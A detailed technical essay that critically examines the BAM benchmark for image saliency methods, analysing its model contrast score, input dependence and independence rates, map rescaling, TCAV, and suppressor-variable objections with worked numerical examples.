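Another of these networks has inputs that resemble BAM's common features. These inputs add the same amount to the score of every class, which leaves the predicted probabilities unchanged, so a method that explains the probabilities should give the inputs no importance. Gradient times input and integrated gradients both had an error of zero. DeepLIFT, which compares the network's activations with those for a baseline input, had an average error of 62.9. *XAI-Units* traced this error to the software library Captum, which applied a normalising step in the wrong place. Applying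 the step to the class scores, as DeepLIFT's creators recommend, reduced the error to zero. With a trained network, it would have been much harder to tell whether the error came from the software or the network.

The same example shows a gap in BAM's checks. When the developers used the class scores without the normalising step, DeepLIFT had an error of 0.99, because the common inputs raise each score. BAM's vanilla gradient maps also explain the score of a single class. If a dog added five to all ten of the scene model's scores, the model's accuracy and probabilities would stay the same, yet a map for the bedroom score could still correctly highlight the dog. Yang and Kim's checks don't rule this out, but comparing the raw scores with and without the object would.

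Even when we know the mechanism, the correct attributions can depend on a convention. In one *XAI-Units* network, one input can cancel another, just as a normal temperature is less reassuring if the patient has just taken a drug for fever. Suppose the temperature would add 3 to the output, but the drug cancels it, leaving the output at 0. *XAI-Units* defines the correct attributions by removing the drug first, which raises the output to 3, and then the temperature, which lowers it to 0. The drug therefore gets −3 and the temperature gets 3. Removing the temperature first would instead leave the output at 0 throughout, so both would get 0.

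Gradient-based methods give 0 to both inputs, so they count as wrong, with a mean squared error of 0.175. Shapley values average over the two orders, which would give 1.5 and −1.5 here. A method that estimates Shapley values by sampling had a lower error, 0.055. If the developers had chosen the other order, the gradient-based methods might have had the lower error.

Hand-built networks may also behave differently from trained ones. On the cancelling task, the error of integrated gradients was 0.175 for the hand-built network but 0.060 for a trained one. The developers suspect that training spreads the cancellation over many units, so fewer gradients are exactly zero. They acknowledge that results on hand-built networks may not hold for networks used in practice.

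For pictures, *XAI-Units* uses trained networks, as BAM does. Its balanced dataset places shapes or dinosaurs on textured backgrounds, with every combination equally common. With a convolutional network, three gradient-based methods put about 95% of their attribution on the object. With a vision transformer, which processes a picture as a set of patches, the same methods put only about 70% there. *XAI-Units* suggests that the transformer may draw on irrelevant patches. The maps could also be wrong, and neither this test nor BAM can distinguish the two explanations.

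*How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026), which tests methods related to Grad-CAM, also relies on balanced backgrounds. It places six kinds of geometric shape on scenes from the *Where's Waldo?* picture books and treats any attribution to the background as an error. This assumes that the network ignores the background completely, which is a stronger assumption than BAM's main comparison needs. BAM's scene model can respond somewhat to the dog, as long as the dog matters more to the object model.

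## Does a method notice that the model has changed?

In a picture of a dog in a bedroom, the object model uses the dog and the scene model uses the bedroom. A saliency map should therefore be brighter on the dog when it explains the object model than when it explains the scene model. The model contrast score (MCS) is this difference in brightness, averaged over many pictures.

The calculation starts with the region attribution, g_c, which is the average saliency inside a marked region of one picture:

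g_c(f, x) = Σ [e(f, x) ⊙ I_c] / Σ I_c

Here f is the model, x is the picture and e(f, x) is the saliency map. I_c is the mask, which is 1 at every dog pixel and 0 elsewhere. The symbol ⊙ means multiplying the map by the mask pixel by pixel, which leaves only the saliency on the dog. The formula adds this up and divides by the number of dog pixels. If a dog covered four pixels, with saliencies of 0.9, 0.7, 0.2 and 0.2, g_c would be 0.5.

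Yang and Kim then average g_c over X_corr, the pictures that the model classifies correctly:

G_c(f, X) = (1/|X_corr|) Σ g_c(f, x), summed over the pictures x in X_corr

They leave out the other pictures so that a network's mistakes don't count against the method that explains it. The MCS is the difference between this average for a model f₁, which needs the region, and a model f₂, which needs it less:

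MCS = G_c(f₁, X_corr) − G_c(f₂, X_corr)

In the main comparison, f₁ is the object model and f₂ is the scene model. If the pasted objects get an average attribution of 0.6 in the first and 0.1 in the second, the MCS is 0.5.

Checking only that the dog gets little saliency in the scene model isn't enough because, as Yang and Kim point out, a meaningless method that gave every pixel a zero would pass perfectly. Its MCS, though, is 0 − 0 = 0. An edge detector also gets 0, because both models are given the same picture with the same edges. A procedure that scrambled its map whenever the weights changed would score about 0 as well, because scrambling doesn't consistently raise the dog's saliency.

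Relative importance gives the sign of the correct difference but not its size. A method with an MCS of zero or less has failed, but a score of 0.5 is not clearly better than 0.3, because nobody knows how large the difference should be. Yang and Kim treat a higher score as better, which would also reward a method that exaggerated the difference.

### The object model against the scene model

Yang and Kim calculated the MCS over 10,000 pictures and reported high scores for TCAV and Grad-CAM. In their example maps, most methods highlight the dog for the object model and not for the scene model. The methods differ in how much their maps change between the two models, which is hard to judge by eye across many pictures.

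They also recalculated the score with random masks in place of the objects' masks. This baseline helps show whether a method's maps are brighter overall for one of the models. If Grad-CAM's maps for the object model were brighter everywhere, for example, random pixels would show a contrast too, and the contrast on the dogs would mean less. Yang and Kim also varied the size and location of the objects, and report that the MCS was robust to both.

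This comparison is weakened by the label changing along with the model. The object model's map explains "dog" and the scene model's map explains "bedroom", so a method that only located whatever the label names would highlight the dog in one and the furniture in the other. It would get an excellent MCS even if it revealed nothing about how either network reached its answer. The series of ten networks with different commonalities avoids this problem because every map in it explains the same scene class.

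### The dog series

For the series, f₁ is the network with commonality k, and f₂ is always the network with k = 1.0, for which the dog is useless. This gives one contrast for each k, and the contrast at k = 1.0 is zero because it compares a network with itself. The contrast should shrink as the dog loses importance. Yang and Kim compare it with the drop in accuracy they measured after removing the dog.

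TCAV followed the accuracy drop most closely, with Grad-CAM just behind. The other methods changed much less. Guided backpropagation hardly changed, and the edges of the dog remained visible in its maps for every network. This fits with Adebayo and colleagues' test, in which guided backpropagation did not respond to random weights.

Yang and Kim measure the agreement with the Pearson correlation coefficient, which describes how closely pairs of values follow a straight line. It ranges from −1 (exactly on a line, with one falling as the other rises) through 0 (no linear relationship) to 1 (exactly on a line, with both rising together). The coefficient stays the same if a constant is added to all of a method's scores or if they are all multiplied by a positive number. A method whose contrast falls from 0.02 to 0 can therefore have the same correlation as one whose contrast falls from 0.6 to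 0, so the correlation doesn't show whether anyone would notice the change in the maps.

The accuracy drops across the ten networks have only two clear levels, one up to k = 0.6 and the other from k = 0.7, so the test is less demanding than it sounds. Three hypothetical methods show how this affects the correlation with the measured drops.

| How the method's contrast changes with k | Correlation |
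|---|---|
| High up to k = 0.6, zero from k = 0.7 | 0.97 |
| Falls by the same amount at every step | 0.87 |
| Follows the chance of the scene given a dog, 1/(10k) | 0.59 |

The method in the first row can't distinguish k = 0.1 from k = 0.6, yet it gets a nearly perfect score. The single jump accounts for 94% of the variation in the drops, so the test is little more than one comparison between two groups of networks. It shows that TCAV and Grad-CAM respond when a feature stops being useful, but it can't show that they measure intermediate degrees of importance. The average fall in the class score when the dog is removed might have been a better target, because it can change even when the predicted class doesn't.

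The pictures listed on PyPI for this comparison show dogs in bedrooms, but the published accuracy drops are for bamboo forests. Anyone repeating the test with these pictures would need to measure the drops again.

### Differences, ratios and shares

Suppose method A gives the dog an average saliency of 0.80 in the object model and 0.60 in the scene model, and method B gives it 0.30 and 0.15. Method A has the higher MCS, 0.20 against 0.15, because MCS is the difference between the two averages. But the dog's saliency falls by half under B and by only a quarter under A.

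Yang and Kim warn that methods can have different scales, so a value of 0.3 might mark an important feature in one method and an unimportant one in another. They give this as a reason for comparing two models instead of looking at one value. But subtraction only removes a constant that a method adds to both models' maps. If one method's values are all twice as large as another's, its MCS is twice as large too.

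*Quantitative Evaluations on Saliency Methods*, the study that built the larger eBAM dataset, shows that this matters in practice. It reports the averages behind each MCS, including those for contrastive excitation backpropagation (CEBP), which subtracts the evidence for all other classes from the evidence for the chosen one. These are the study's results for ResNet-50, with the ratio of the two averages added.

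| Method | Object model | Scene model | MCS | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.754 | 0.261 | 0.492 | 2.9 |
| CEBP | 0.293 | 0.025 | 0.268 | 11.7 |
| Vanilla gradient | 0.090 | 0.019 | 0.071 | 4.7 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.076 | 0.029 | 0.046 | 2.6 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.050 | 0.027 | 0.024 | 1.9 |

Grad-CAM's MCS is about seven times that of the vanilla gradient. But from the object model to the scene model, the object's saliency falls by 79% with the vanilla gradient and by 65% with Grad-CAM. Grad-CAM also gives the object more saliency in the scene model, where it should matter little, than the vanilla gradient does in the object model.

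The same study calls Grad-CAM's high MCS unfair and proposes the model contrast ratio (MCR) as an alternative. For each picture, MCR is the share of the object model's total saliency that falls on the object, minus the same share for the scene model. (The printed formula names the object model twice, which must be a misprint.) Multiplying a map by a constant doesn't change these shares, so a method gains nothing from having larger values. On ResNet-50, CEBP has the highest MCR at 0.653, followed by the vanilla gradient at 0.310, and Grad-CAM has the lowest at 0.205.

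But Grad-CAM's coarse map lowers its MCR. For ResNet-50, the map starts as a grid of 7 by 7 cells, so an object a third to a half the length of the picture spans only about two to three and a half cells, and some of the saliency inevitably spills over its edges. VGG16, an older type of network, gives a grid of 14 by 14, and there Grad-CAM's MCR is 0.693, second only to CEBP. Unlike the MCS, which uses only the saliency inside the mask, the MCR therefore partly measures how precisely a method locates the object.

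A simple ratio becomes very large when the scene model's average is close to zero, even if both averages are small, so none of the three measures is clearly the right one. All five methods have a positive contrast on both networks, and that result holds when the measure changes, but the ranking of the methods doesn't. Even guided backpropagation's poor result depends on the network. On VGG16, its average falls from 0.060 to 0.009, a ratio of 6.7, which is better than the vanilla gradient's 5.8 and Grad-CAM's 3.8.

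A count of the pictures in which the object gets more saliency from the object model than from the scene model would avoid some of these difficulties. The count would stay the same if all of a method's values doubled, and it would use only the sign of the difference, which is all that relative importance provides. It would still depend on how each map is rescaled.

### How rescaling changes the score

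Rescaling a map to run from 0 to 1 usually means subtracting its lowest value from every pixel and dividing by the difference between its highest and lowest values. The brightest pixel then becomes 1 in every map, whether its original value was large or small.

The MCS can therefore change when the raw attribution of the dog doesn't. Suppose the dog averages 2 in both models' raw maps and the darkest pixel in each map is 0. In the object model's map, the brightest pixel is 4, so the dog's average becomes 0.5 after rescaling. In the scene model's map, a pixel on the bed reaches 10, so the dog's average becomes 0.2. The contrast of 0.3 comes entirely from the bed. The MCS can also be zero when the dog's raw attribution does change. If every raw value in the scene model's map were a tenth of its value in the object model's, the rescaled maps would be identical and the contrast would be zero,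 although the dog had lost 90% of its attribution.

The contrast in the first example isn't necessarily an error. The dog matters less to the scene model than the bed does, and the rescaled score can be read as importance relative to the brightest pixel. Comparing raw values can also mislead. Doubling all of a network's class scores would double the gradients without changing the class it chooses for any picture, so larger raw attributions may reflect the scale of a network's outputs rather than greater reliance on the dog.

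Sundararajan and Taly (2018), in *A Note about: Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*, write that rescaling a map between its lowest and highest values "destroys the magnitude information". When they randomised the weights of a network that recognises handwritten digits, the sum of the integrated gradients fell towards zero, but rescaling the maps hid this drop.

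*Visual-TCAV* (2024), which maps where a concept appears in a picture, tested the effect by comparing maps that were each rescaled separately with maps scaled to fixed limits for each concept, estimated from example pictures. With separate rescaling, average saliency on pictures without the concept rose from 0.0001 to 0.4406 for one concept and from 0.0003 to 0.2668 for another, but hardly changed for a third. The same may happen with the scene model, since rescaling will make some pixels bright even if its map has no strong values.

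*Normalization Matters in Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (2021), a study of using saliency maps to find objects, warns that a few very large or small values can also distort all the others during rescaling. Yang and Kim reduce this risk by capping each map at its 99th percentile, so the top 1% of pixels (about 164 in a 128-by-128 map) all get the same value.

The cap can make a large difference. *Exploring Principled Visualizations for Deep Network Attributions* (Sundararajan, Xu and colleagues, 2019) examines an integrated gradients map for a photograph of a fireboat, using the brightest pixels that together held 75% of the attribution. The faintest of these pixels had about 1/25 of the map's highest value before capping and 1/5 afterwards, so its rescaled saliency would rise from 0.04 to 0.2 with no change to the network or the attribution method. Grad-CAM's smooth maps have fewer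 isolated bright pixels, so the cap probably affects them less. The choice of cap can therefore widen or narrow the gap in MCS between two methods.

Discarding negative values can also change the contrast between models. Yang and Kim discard them because BAM tests for false positives. Suppose half of the dog's pixels have a raw attribution of 3 and half have −3 in one model, and the values are 1 and −1 in the other. The raw average is zero in both models. Replacing the negative values with zeros makes the averages 1.5 and 0.5, so a contrast appears before any rescaling. Sundararajan and colleagues found that positive and negative values often lie on either side of the same edge, where the negative ones add little information. But sometimes a whole feature counts against the prediction, and they recommend showing experts both signs first.

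Another option is to ignore the sign of each pixel's score, which can make a method appear insensitive to a change in the model. In early tests on handwritten digits, Adebayo and colleagues found that integrated gradients maps stayed almost the same when they randomised the model's weights. Sundararajan and Taly, who helped to invent the method, repeated the test and kept the signs. The correlation between the maps' pixel rankings before and after randomisation fell to zero.

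They traced part of the original result to the black background, which covers nearly 80% of a typical digit picture and gets zero attribution from any network when the baseline is black. Without those pixels, the correlation settled at about 0.4 even with the signs removed. That is close to the 0.42 correlation between two maps made by multiplying the same picture by different random numbers. Their results cover only one method and simple pictures, but they show that how someone processes a map can determine whether the method seems sensitive to a change in the model.

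Researchers haven't settled on one way to process saliency maps. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, describes rescaling between the lowest and highest values as widely used. *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (2024) keeps only positive values, partly because methods like Grad-CAM produce no others, and rescales each map separately because some of its tests use fixed thresholds. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) instead uses absolute values and rescales every map to a range of 0 to 1, so that its tests compare where the saliency falls rather than "arbitrary scale differences". That is reasonable for a test of location, but the MCS compares levels of saliency, which rescaling alters.

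*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations* (2022) divides each map by the square root of its average squared value. This depends less on a single extreme pixel, but it also gives the same result for a map and a copy with every value divided by ten. The signed option in Google's saliency library, described on GitHub, scales maps to between −1 and 1 and keeps zero at zero, which preserves the difference between evidence for and against a class.

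A practical check for the MCS would be to calculate the scores under several of these procedures and see whether the methods keep the same order. One reason to do this is that *From Flexibility to Manipulation* (2024) found that people can easily manipulate the results of deletion-style tests through their choice of settings. It also cites earlier studies of how normalisation affects randomisation tests.

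### Comparing TCAV with the pixel methods

TCAV produces no saliency map, so Yang and Kim define its MCS as the TCAV score of an object in the object model minus its score in the scene model. They find the direction that represents "dog" inside a network by using 100 pictures with a pasted dog and 100 scenes without an object. They calculate a score at each of several layers, discard any that fail a statistical test (p > 0.01), and average the rest.

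Both kinds of score run from 0 to 1, but they measure different things. The TCAV score is 1 if moving slightly towards "dog" raises the class score in every picture, however small the increase. A region attribution is 1 only if every pixel of the dog is as bright as the brightest part of the map.

A score of 0 also means something different for TCAV, namely that the concept consistently counts against the class. If the scene model ignored dogs, moving towards "dog" should raise the bedroom score about as often as it lowers it, for a TCAV score of about 0.5. Even with a perfect 1 for the object model, the MCS would then be about 0.5. Reaching an MCS of 1 would also require a TCAV score of 0 in the scene model, so TCAV would get a higher MCS if dogs consistently lowered that model's bedroom score than if the model ignored them.

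The statistical test is meant to remove scores that could be due to chance, but we would expect a score near 0.5 from a layer of the scene model that ignores dogs. Discarding those layers leaves the ones where dogs seem to have an effect. Yang and Kim don't specify what happens if no layer passes.

The TCAV baseline replaces the dog with random concepts. These should matter equally little to both models, so the difference between them should be about zero, but the first version of the paper reports −0.3. This suggests that TCAV's contrast should be well above 0.3 before anyone relies on it. The baseline also can't show whether the direction represents dogs in particular. The comparison scenes contain no objects, so the direction might represent any pasted object. Using scenes with pasted trucks instead would help to rule this out.

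TCAV's high score in the object-versus-scene comparison is therefore not good evidence that it explains models better than the pixel methods. The dog series allows a fairer comparison because the correlation doesn't depend on either method's scale. TCAV leads only narrowly in that series.

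## Does a method give a pasted object less credit than the scene it covers?

The model contrast score compares two networks, whereas the input dependence rate (IDR) uses only the scene model, f_s. It compares that model's saliency maps for two versions of the same picture, such as a bedroom with a pasted dog and the bedroom alone. The dog doesn't help to identify a bedroom, but the piece of bed or wall behind it might, so the area where the dog is pasted should get less saliency than the same area without the dog.

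IDR = (1/|X_cf|) Σ 1[g_c(f_s, x_cf) < g_c(f_s, x_¬cf)], summed over the pairs of pictures

Here x_cf is the picture with the object, x_¬cf is the same scene without it, and |X_cf| is the number of pairs. The region attribution g_c is again the average rescaled saliency inside the mask, which covers the same pixels in both pictures. The expression 1[…] equals 1 if the inequality holds and 0 otherwise. Yang and Kim count only pictures that the model classifies correctly.

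Four invented pairs show how this works.

| Picture | Saliency of the object | Saliency of the scene it covers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog in a bedroom | 0.10 | 0.30 | Pass |
| Truck in a bowling alley | 0.20 | 0.25 | Pass |
| Zebra in a bamboo forest | 0.05 | 0.40 | Pass |
| Dog in a corn field | 0.60 | 0.15 | Fail |

Three of the four pairs pass, so the IDR is 75%. In the corn field, the map gives more importance to the dog than to the corn it hides, which is a false positive explanation if the dog matters less. Yang and Kim therefore call 1 − IDR, here 25%, the false positive rate. This rate is calculated per picture and counts only errors inside the mask, so wrongly highlighting a patch of sky above the corn would not raise it.

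Ties count as failures because the formula requires the object to get strictly less credit. A map of all zeros would have an IDR of 0% and a "false positive rate" of 100%, even though it highlights nothing. This rule stops an empty map from passing, but could be slightly unfair to Grad-CAM, which sets negative values to zero. If a dog is pasted near the ceiling and Grad-CAM gives that area exactly zero in both pictures, the pair fails although neither map contains an error.

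### What Yang and Kim found

Grad-CAM and the vanilla gradient had the highest IDRs. Yang and Kim point out that the vanilla gradient also takes the least computation, since many of the other methods compute it as a first step. They recommend these two methods where a low false positive rate is critical.

The researchers ran ten trials of 100 pairs each and reported the standard deviation across trials. If a method's true IDR were 75%, the IDR measured in a single trial would typically be off by about four points by chance. If the trials used different pairs, the average of all ten would typically be off by only about 1.4 points. The first version of the paper used a single set of 100 images, and the same two methods came out on top.

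With random masks in place of the objects' masks, the IDR was about 50%, as we would expect if adding an object is as likely to raise the saliency of an arbitrary set of pixels as to lower it. But a useless method could score above or below 50%, depending on the pictures. An edge detector would pass whenever the object had fewer edges than the scenery behind it, so it might do well on trucks in bamboo forests and badly on zebras against plain walls. A filter that highlighted smooth areas would do the opposite. Neither uses the network, so both would get a model contrast score of zero. A high IDR is therefore more convincing when the method also has a clearly positive contrast.

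The vanilla gradient has a high IDR but a low model contrast score. Yang and Kim take this as a sign that the scores complement each other. The gap arises partly because the vanilla gradient's region attributions tend to be small. That limits the model contrast score, which is a difference between two averages, but doesn't affect the IDR, which counts how often the object's attribution is lower than that of the scene it covers.

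TCAV has no IDR because it scores a concept over a whole set of pictures, while IDR requires a score for one region of one picture. Breaking TCAV down by picture wouldn't help, because IDR also requires a score for whatever the dog covers. That might be half a pillow and some wallpaper, and nobody has a set of example pictures for that.

### Small and large errors count the same

If the dog in the corn field had a saliency of 0.16 instead of 0.60, the IDR in the example would still be 75%, even though most people would notice a difference of 0.45 between the two maps but not one of 0.01. Passing by a small margin also counts in full. A dog with a saliency of 0.70 passes if the scene behind it had 0.71, although a person looking at the map would conclude that the network used the dog.

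This can put methods in the wrong order. Suppose one method fails on 10 of 100 pairs, by 0.5 each time, and another fails on 20, by 0.01 each time. The first has the better IDR, 90% against 80%, but it is much more likely to mislead someone. Publishing the spread of the differences alongside the IDR would show this, although the differences, like the model contrast score, would depend on each method's scale.

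### Does the covered scene always matter more?

The ideal IDR score is 100%, which is right only if the hidden part of the scene matters more than the object in every picture. Yang and Kim left out scene photographs that already contained any of their ten kinds of object, which helps because a pasted dog never covers a real one. But it may cover a blank stretch of ceiling, which would be nearly as useless as the dog for recognising a bedroom.

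The paper's evidence for individual pictures is that the scene model's confidence rose without the object in 79.5% of them according to its table, or 86.7% according to its text. A perfect method could therefore have an IDR anywhere from about 80% (or 87%) to 100%, depending on how often the object should get less credit in the other pictures. Either way, a method that scores 98% isn't clearly better than one that scores 90%.

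Many of the rises in confidence were probably tiny. In the first version of the paper, Yang and Kim measured how much the scene model's output changed when they removed the object, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. When the prediction stayed the same, the median divergence was about 8 × 10⁻⁸. For a network that gives "bedroom" a probability of 99%, that corresponds to a change of about 0.004 percentage points. In a typical picture, replacing the dog with the scene behind it made almost no difference to the output, so it is hard to say that a map must rank one above the other.

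The evidence from average accuracy is also uncertain. The scene model's rise from 94.0% to 95.5% without the objects appears only in the revised paper. The first version gave 93.6% instead of 95.5%, a slight fall. The two models' other accuracies are the same in both versions, and Yang and Kim don't explain why this one changed. The later figure may be a correction, but anyone relying on the argument should measure the scene model's accuracy without the objects again, using the released model.

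The first version also reports that 98.3% of the scene model's correct answers stayed correct without the object. The other 1.7% became wrong, so the premise seems to be false for those pictures. The IDR would leave them out if it counted only pictures that the model classified correctly both with and without the object, but in some of the remaining pictures the object may have helped without deciding the answer.

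A simple improvement would be to calculate the IDR only for pairs in which the score for the correct scene clearly rises when the object is removed. This would leave fewer pairs, but a failure on one of them would be better evidence against the method.

### When highlighting the object could be correct

A network may also have a reason to use an object that carries no information about the label. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) gives a simple example. The label z is either 1 or −1. One feature is the label plus some interference, x₁ = z + η, and another is only the interference, x₂ = η. On its own, x₂ carries no information about the label. But x₁ − x₂ = z, so a model that subtracts x₂ from x₁ is always right. If z is 1 and the interference is 3, the features are 4 and 3, and the difference is 1.

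A feature like x₂ is called a suppressor variable. It has no statistical association with the label but helps the model remove noise from a feature that does. The vanilla gradient in this example is 1 for x₁ and −1 for x₂, so the two features have equal influence. BAM would miss the suppressor here because it discards negative attributions. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) describes a variant in which the first feature is the label minus the interference. The model adds the two features, so both gradients are 1, and BAM would count the suppressor's attribution in full.

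Haufe and colleagues suggest that an uninformative object covering part of an informative one could be a suppressor, and BAM's pictures come close to fitting that description. The scene model can't recover the part of a bed hidden behind an opaque dog, but it might learn to cancel the dog's effect on its output. Suppose the network confuses brown fur with the polished wood of a bowling alley, which lowers its score for "bedroom". It could learn to recognise the dog's face and use it to raise the score again. A map for "bedroom" that highlighted the face would then accurately reflect what the network does, but IDR would count the highlight as a false positive if it were strong enough.

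The checks on the scene model can't rule this out. In Haufe and colleagues' example, a change in the interference alters both features by opposite amounts, so the output stays the same even though the model uses both. Similarly, removing the whole dog would remove both the misleading fur and the correcting face, so the answer might hardly change. Covering only the face could reveal the effect if the bedroom score fell more than it does when the whole dog is removed. Such a picture would be somewhat out-of-distribution, so the result would need careful interpretation.

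Whether the highlighted face is an error depends on what "important" means. Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2021), in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, distinguish a feature's influence on the model's decision from its statistical relation to the label. In their example, a model diagnoses a disease that is equally common in men and women from a blood marker whose normal level differs between them. The model can diagnose more accurately by adjusting for sex, and sex then influences its decisions. But a doctor who saw sex highlighted might wrongly conclude that it affects the risk of the disease.

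They argue that a feature should count as important only if it has a statistical relation to the label. The dog is never important to the scene model by that standard, so IDR is right to penalise a map that highlights it, whether or not the dog is a suppressor. But this makes the test partly about the data. Someone who wants to know what the network responds to, which is what BAM was designed to help with, would want the map to show the face.

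The stricter standard has its own drawback, because two features can be informative together even when neither is informative alone, as *cc-Shapley* (2026) points out. In one task from *XAI-TRIS* (Clark, Wilming and Haufe, 2023), each picture contains two shapes, each either added to the background (a positive sign) or subtracted from it (a negative sign). The label depends on whether the two signs match, so both shapes are plainly important, although neither sign predicts the label alone. *XAI-TRIS* avoids the problem by also counting as important any features that determine the label by construction.

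### How often do methods highlight suppressors?

Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues derived the attributions for the linear example mathematically, allowing the interference in the two features to be only partly correlated. Gradients, integrated gradients, LIME and SHAP all give the suppressor some importance whenever the interference is correlated. The suppressor's weight can be more than twice that of the informative feature. The Pattern method gives the suppressor zero importance because it measures how each feature varies with the model's output across the data. In the simple version above, that output is z, which is unrelated to η.

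A linear model with two features is much simpler than a ResNet-50. *XAI-TRIS* ran a broader test of sixteen methods on three types of model, using images of shapes on noisy backgrounds or photographs. Popular methods often did no better than edge detectors or random maps, and they marked pixels unrelated to the label as important. These studies make the objection plausible, but they don't show that BAM's scene model uses the pasted objects in this way.

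The experiment closest to IDR suggests a simpler reason for many failures. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained networks to distinguish cats from dogs, with a translucent watermark on some of the pictures. For one group of networks, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had the watermark. For another, half of each did, which made it as uninformative as BAM's pasted objects. A third group was trained without it. The researchers then made saliency maps for the same test pictures with and without the watermark, and divided the average importance of the watermarked area by the average for the whole picture.

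This ratio was about 1 without the watermark and about 2 with it, in all three groups and for all five attribution methods. The watermark's presence explained 45% to 67% of the variation in the ratio, while whether it had been informative or balanced in training explained only 2% to 3%. Yet the networks that could use the watermark clearly did, since they performed much worse once it was no longer associated with dogs. Most pairs from the balanced group would probably fail IDR.

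The methods gave the watermark less importance in the balanced networks than in the networks that never saw one. If suppression were the main cause, they should have given it more, because only the balanced networks had a chance to learn to remove it. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues conclude that the methods respond mostly to how visually prominent something is. They didn't test Grad-CAM or the vanilla gradient, the two methods that did best on IDR, so their result is weak evidence about those two. They also used the absolute values of the importance scores, whereas BAM discards negative scores.

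Integrated gradients is the only method both studies tested, and its maps depended on how the pictures stored colour. When the researchers repeated the experiment with 0 standing for white and 1 for black, the watermark lowered the importance of its area in the two groups trained with watermarks, although the pictures looked the same. This is probably because integrated gradients multiplies by each pixel's distance from the baseline, and a baseline of zero is black in one system and white in the other. In BAM, this could make a pale dog on a dark sofa fail and a dark dog on a pale sofa pass, even if the scene model treated both dogs alike. Comparing the IDR for light and dark objects would show how much of a method's score comes from brightness.

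## Does a method ignore a visible patch that leaves the output unchanged?

The input dependence rate assumes that the scene behind a pasted dog matters more than the dog, which may be false for some pictures. BAM's third score, the input independence rate (IIR), doesn't need that assumption. Yang and Kim put a dog into a scene and adjust the dog's pixels until the network's output is almost the same as it was without the dog, though a person can still see it. They argue that if the output barely changes, the explanation shouldn't change much either, so the saliency of that region should stay about the same.

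Kindermans, Hooker, Been Kim and colleagues (2017) had already proposed a similar principle, input invariance, in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*. It requires a saliency method to mirror the model's sensitivity to changes in the input. When they added a constant to the input data that had no effect on the model, many methods gave misleading attributions. The results of BAM's test are harder to interpret because a pasted dog adds content to the picture and hides some of what was there, whereas a constant shift adds no new content.

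### Making the patch

Let x be the original picture and δ the change to it, so that the new picture is x + δ. If a bamboo pixel has a brightness of 90 and the new pixel in its place has 150, δ is 60 there. The search for a suitable δ starts from a picture of a dog and proceeds in steps, each of which should reduce a quantity called the loss:

L = ‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖² − η₁‖δ‖² + η₂[(x + δ − p_max)⁺ + (p_min − x − δ)⁺] + η₃ Σ δ ⊙ (J − I_c)

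Here f(x) is the list of the network's scores for all the classes, before it converts them to probabilities. The first term is the squared distance between the lists with and without the patch, so it is small only if every score stays close to its original value. The second term lowers the loss as the change to the picture gets larger. Without it, the loss would be lowest at δ = 0, which removes the dog. The weight η₁, which Yang and Kim set to 0.01, controls how much the size of the patch counts.

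The third term keeps the pixels within the valid range, for example 0 to 255. The ⁺ sign replaces negative numbers with zero, so a pixel at 260 adds 5 to the bracket, a pixel at −3 adds 3, and a pixel at 200 adds nothing. The last term discourages changes outside the patch. I_c is the mask and J is a grid of ones, so J − I_c is 1 outside the patch and 0 inside it. As printed, this term would reward darkening pixels outside the patch, because darkening makes δ negative. Yang and Kim presumably meant to penalize the size of the change, whatever its sign.

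The search uses gradient descent:

δ_(t+1) = δ_t − λ ∂L/∂δ

The derivative gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and each step goes the opposite way. The default step size, λ, is 500. The loss has no term for resemblance to a dog, so the patch looks like one only because the search starts from a dog and doesn't move too far from it.

In the example Yang and Kim show, the output changed by 0.2, while the norm of the output (the square root of the sum of its squared scores) was 31.9. If 0.2 is a squared distance, as in the loss, the scores moved by about 0.45, or 1.4% of the norm. At worst, that would lower a probability of 99% to about 98%, though it could change the predicted class if the top two scores were nearly equal.

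This check is stricter than the ones on the scene model because it would also detect a dog that raised every class score equally.

Such patches are possible because a patch 40 pixels square has 4,800 colour values to adjust, while only ten scores have to stay the same. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) went further and replaced the content of whole pictures. They built an ImageNet classifier that can run backwards, from its internal representation to a picture. They then combined the class scores from one photograph with the rest of the representation from another and ran the network in reverse. The resulting picture looked like the second photograph but had exactly the same 1,000 class probabilities as the first. A similar gradient-based attack on a standard ResNet-152 matched the scores approximately.

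The network in BAM's released version of the test learned only from scenes, according to PyPI, and the test pictures are 100 bamboo forests. A dog patch is therefore out-of-distribution for it, unlike the composites in BAM's other tests. This matters less than it would in a deletion test, because the search measures the output on the patched picture itself. But a method may behave differently on such a picture than on ordinary photographs.

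The test doesn't depend on BAM's images or training, and works with any network whose gradients are accessible. But a patch that leaves one network's scores unchanged will probably change another's, so anyone testing a new network needs to make new patches.

### Scoring the change in saliency

For each picture that the network classifies correctly, the IIR compares the region attribution g_c, the average rescaled saliency inside the mask, with and without the patch:

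IIR = (1/|X_corr|) Σ 1[ |g_c(f, x + δ) − g_c(f, x)| / g_c(f, x) < t ]

The fraction is the change in saliency divided by its original value. A picture passes if the fraction is below the threshold t, which Yang and Kim set at 10%. Three invented cases show how this works.

| Saliency without the patch | Saliency with the patch | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.21 | 5% | Pass |
| 0.20 | 0.23 | 15% | Fail |
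| 0.020 | 0.025 | 25% | Fail |

One of the three pictures passes, so the IIR is 33%. The third picture fails even though its saliency changed by only 0.005, which is about one step on a screen with 256 shades of grey and too small for anyone to notice. A rise from 0.80 to 0.87 is about 18 steps, but it passes because it is only a 9% change.

Yang and Kim chose the threshold by eye, judging that for most methods a person could see the difference in the dog's region once its saliency changed by more than 10%. They say the right threshold depends on the application, such as whether the images are mostly black or mostly white. But no single percentage can match what people notice at both low and high saliency. Also requiring a minimum absolute change would stop the third picture from counting as a failure.

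The formula is also undefined when the original saliency is zero, because it divides by that number. This could happen with Grad-CAM, which may assign zero saliency to a whole region.

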